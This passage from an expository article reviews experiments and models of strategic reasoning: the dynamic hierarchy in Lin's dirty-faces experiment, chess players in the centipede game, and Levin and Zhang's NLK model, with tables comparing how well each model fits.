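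The dynamic version's advantage over the static version comes from a difference in their level-0 rules, although Lin attributes it to letting players learn during the game. In the static version, a level-0 player chooses with equal probability among three reduced plans (claim in period 1, claim in period 2, or never claim), and so claims in period 1 a third of the time instead of half. By Battigalli's theorem, weighting the reduced plans correctly would make the static predictions essentially the same as the dynamic ones.

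### Period by period or planned in advance

Lin's newer experiment tests whether this difference affects how people play. At the University of California, Irvine, 118 undergraduates each played 12 two-player games of up to five periods, with random partners. Sixty decided period by period, and the other 58 chose in advance to claim in a particular period or never to claim. A correct claim in period 1 earned $2, and a wrong one cost between $5 and about $13, depending on the game. Average earnings were $33.36, including $10 for attending.

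Equilibrium predicts the same behaviour whether players decide period by period or choose a plan. In the dynamic hierarchy, a level-0 player who has not claimed in period 1 claims in period 2 with probability 1/2 when deciding period by period, but with probability 1/5 when following a plan, because only one of the five remaining plans is to claim in period 2.

One group of players decided period by period, and the other chose plans. When they saw a clean face, more than 80% of players in both groups claimed in period 1. When they saw a dirty face and the game continued, 60% of those deciding period by period claimed in period 2, compared with 22% of those choosing plans. Equilibrium cannot explain a gap this large.

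The dynamic hierarchy also predicts how the gap should vary with payoffs. Lin used the levels estimated from Bayer and Chan's data to choose six combinations of payoffs and discounting, so that the predicted gap would be large in one game, small in four and negative in another. Four of the games show the pattern. The second column gives the expected gain from a claim in period 1 after seeing a dirty face, divided by the expected loss:

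| Discount factor | Gain relative to loss | Predicted gap (percentage points) | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 31 | 31 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 7 | 43 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | −19 | 43 |

The observed gap was between 30 and 43 points in all six games, including those where the theory predicted almost no gap, so the match in the first row, which Lin emphasises, may well be a coincidence. If everyone were level 0, the gap would be 30 points in every game. The experiment supports the prediction that the format matters, but not the predicted effect of payoffs on the gap.

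Payoffs did affect behaviour within each group, and players generally claimed more often in period 2 when the possible gain was larger. Equilibrium predicts no such effect. Quantal response also allows for it, so Lin compared the models again. This time, Lin added versions with a second parameter, including one with "cursed" players, who underestimate how much others' moves depend on private information:

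| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood, period by period | Log-likelihood, plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic hierarchy | 1 | −672 | −1,101 |
| Quantal response | 1 | −648 | −1,211 |
| Cursed players with quantal response | 2 | −648 | −1,168 |
| Dynamic hierarchy with quantal response | 2 | −635 | −1,101 |

The dynamic hierarchy model fits behavior well when players submit plans, but it fits the period-by-period game well only if higher-level players also make random errors. Without those errors, the best-fitting estimate puts 76% of players at level 0 and implies that only about 62% of players would claim immediately on seeing a clean face, when more than 80% did.

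### Chess players and the centipede game

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players play the six-move centipede game with a doubling pot. If the first player stopped at once, he or she got $4 and the second player got $1. If both players always passed, they got $256 and $64. The first player stopped at once, as in equilibrium, in 69% of games, and all 26 Grandmasters who moved first did so.

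Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009), in *Checkmate*, repeated the experiment with the same payoffs with 206 players recruited at two American chess tournaments. Only 3.9% of the first movers stopped at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did.

The same people also played a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. The second player can force a win by making the total 10, then 20, and so on. In another version, players could add up to 10. Fifteen people played both versions without a mistake. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. They could clearly reason backwards, so an inability to do so cannot explain why they passed.

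First movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for stopping. Passing can therefore be rational for a player who expects others to pass, which fits level-k reasoning. But 37% of the players who reached the last move also passed there and gave up $64, which no player above level 0 would do for money alone. One Grandmaster who reached the last move explained that the opponent was a friend who could be trusted.

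The conflict between the two experiments remains unexplained. Levitt and colleagues suggest that tournament players are used to cooperating, for example by agreeing to draw, but the same habit should have affected Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players. Unlike Palacios-Huerta and Volij, Levitt and colleagues did not tell players who their opponents were, although most players probably assumed they were facing other chess players.

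Palacios-Huerta and Volij also ran a laboratory experiment that varied the opponent, with everyone knowing whether they faced a student or a chess player. Levin and Zhang fitted their NLK model, where λ is the weight on a naive opponent, to these data and to Levitt and colleagues' results. The error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed probabilities of stopping, weighted by the number of decisions:

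| First and second mover | First movers who stop at once | Best λ | Error | Best single level | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, student | 3% | 0.35 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.21 |
| Student, chess player | 30% | 0.10 | 0.24 | 5 | 0.37 |
| Chess player, student | 37.5% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 4 | 0.39 |
| Chess player, chess player | 72.5% | 0 | 0.28 | 6 or above | 0.28 |
| Levitt and colleagues' chess players | 3.9% | 0.50 | 0.13 | 2 | 0.19 |

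(For students against chess players, Levin and Zhang's text names level 4 as the best level, but level 5 has a slightly smaller error in their table.)

The laboratory rows are good evidence that beliefs about opponents matter. Students stopped immediately ten times as often when they faced chess players, and the estimated λ fell, as expected under the model. The last row is harder to interpret. Levin and Zhang attribute the difference between the two groups of chess players to different beliefs, with a λ of 0 for one group and 0.5 for the other, but nobody measured those beliefs, so the λ values describe the difference without explaining it.

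The comparison with level-k also depends on which levels are included. A mixture of levels 1, 2 and 3 fits better than NLK for students playing students (an error of 0.157 against 0.163) and for Levitt and colleagues' players (0.09 against 0.13), but worse for the other three groups. A chess player who stops immediately is at level 6 or above, which the mixture excludes.

### What a good fit can establish

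The choice of statistical method can reverse a ranking. Levin and Zhang also analysed data from the request game described earlier, where undercutting the other player by exactly one dollar earns a bonus. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, 74% of players asked for $17, $18 or $19, the choices of level-3, level-2 and level-1 players respectively, compared with 45% in equilibrium.

| Model | Mean squared error | Log-likelihood when players make errors |
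|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 137 | −230 |
| Mixture of levels 1 to 3 | 36 | −198 |
| NLK | 28 | −210 |

NLK has the smaller squared error, but the mixture fits better if players are assumed to make random errors that are rarer when they lose more payoff. The mixture has one more free parameter than NLK, but it still fits better after the standard penalties for extra parameters. The best-fitting λ also changes, from 0.66 to 0.85. Both models clearly fit better than equilibrium here, but the data are not enough to determine which of the two is better.

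The average level estimated for a group of people is also not fixed. It seems to reflect the difficulty and format of the game as well as the players' ability. In Bayer and Chan's data, the average level is 1.27 with two players, which implies that 28% of players are at level 0. With three players, the average is 0.37 and the implied share is 69%. Lin's students all came from one pool, but in the model that allows errors at higher levels, their average level is 1.31 when they decide period by period and 0.39 when they choose plans.

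Comparisons of the same person's play in different games give mixed results. Grehl and Tutić found that people who were good at backward induction also tended to reason well in the dirty-faces game. Levitt and colleagues found no systematic relationship between skill in the race to 100 and stopping in the centipede game. These findings are compatible because a player can solve the race by logic alone, and can do the same in the dirty-faces game when the other players are rational computers. In the centipede game, the best choice also depends on what the opponent will do, and some people care about the opponent's payoff.

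Even within the race to 100, a small change in how much players could add made a large difference. When the winning totals were 10, 20, 30 and so on, a player found the winning strategy at the earliest opportunity in 57% of pairs. The share fell to 13% when players could add up to 10, which changed the winning totals to 1, 12, 23 and so on.

### Experience and the case for level-k

Experience sometimes brings people closer to equilibrium. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's laboratory subjects played ten games each. According to the working-paper version, *Field Centipedes*, chess players facing one another quickly converged on stopping immediately, while students facing students kept departing from equilibrium.

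Levin and Zhang found partial convergence toward equilibrium in an auction experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel. Each of two bidders saw a private number between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum of the two numbers. The higher bidder won and paid the other's bid. In equilibrium, people bid twice their own number, so bids rise by 2 for each unit increase in that number. A level-1 bidder bids their own number plus 2.5, so bids rise by 1. Actual bids rose by 1.00 per unit in the first 18 periods and by 1.31 in periods 19 to 42. The best-fitting λ fell from 1, which is level-1 play, to 0.75.

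Defenders of level-k can accept such results. Lin and Palfrey describe the standard model as a theory of how people play a game for the first time, and they expect some convergence among experienced players, such as firms that compete for years. Ho and Su's version includes learning between repetitions. The defense is reasonable, but it makes first-round play the proper test of the standard model, and many experiments pool results from several rounds.

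Another reply is that evidence for level-k also comes from data other than choices. Lin cites brain-imaging research and an eye-tracking study of sender-receiver games, in which an informed player sends a message to an uninformed one. Lin's own experiment recorded how long people took to decide. Among people who saw a dirty face, those who planned to claim took longer when they chose a later period, from 12 seconds for period 1 to 23 seconds for period 5. Those who planned never to claim took only 14 seconds. This suggests that many of them used a simple rule, as a level-1 player would, instead of working through all five periods.

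The best way to address the worry about flexible models is to test their predictions on other data. Lin and Palfrey used an experiment by García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík with four centipede games. For three of the games, but not the fourth, the dynamic hierarchy predicts that play ends earlier when people choose move by move than when they choose plans. The data matched the predictions in all four games. The fourth game is a useful check because a general tendency to stop earlier when choosing move by move would have appeared there too.

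Tobias Brünner tested NLK in a similar way with experimental tournaments. Levin and Zhang report that NLK predicted behaviour in a modified tournament better than the other models Brünner considered, including equilibrium and level-k without updating. But in a three-player guessing game run by David Gill and Victoria Prowse, the simplest versions of NLK and level-k both predicted first-round guesses poorly, and equilibrium did much worse.
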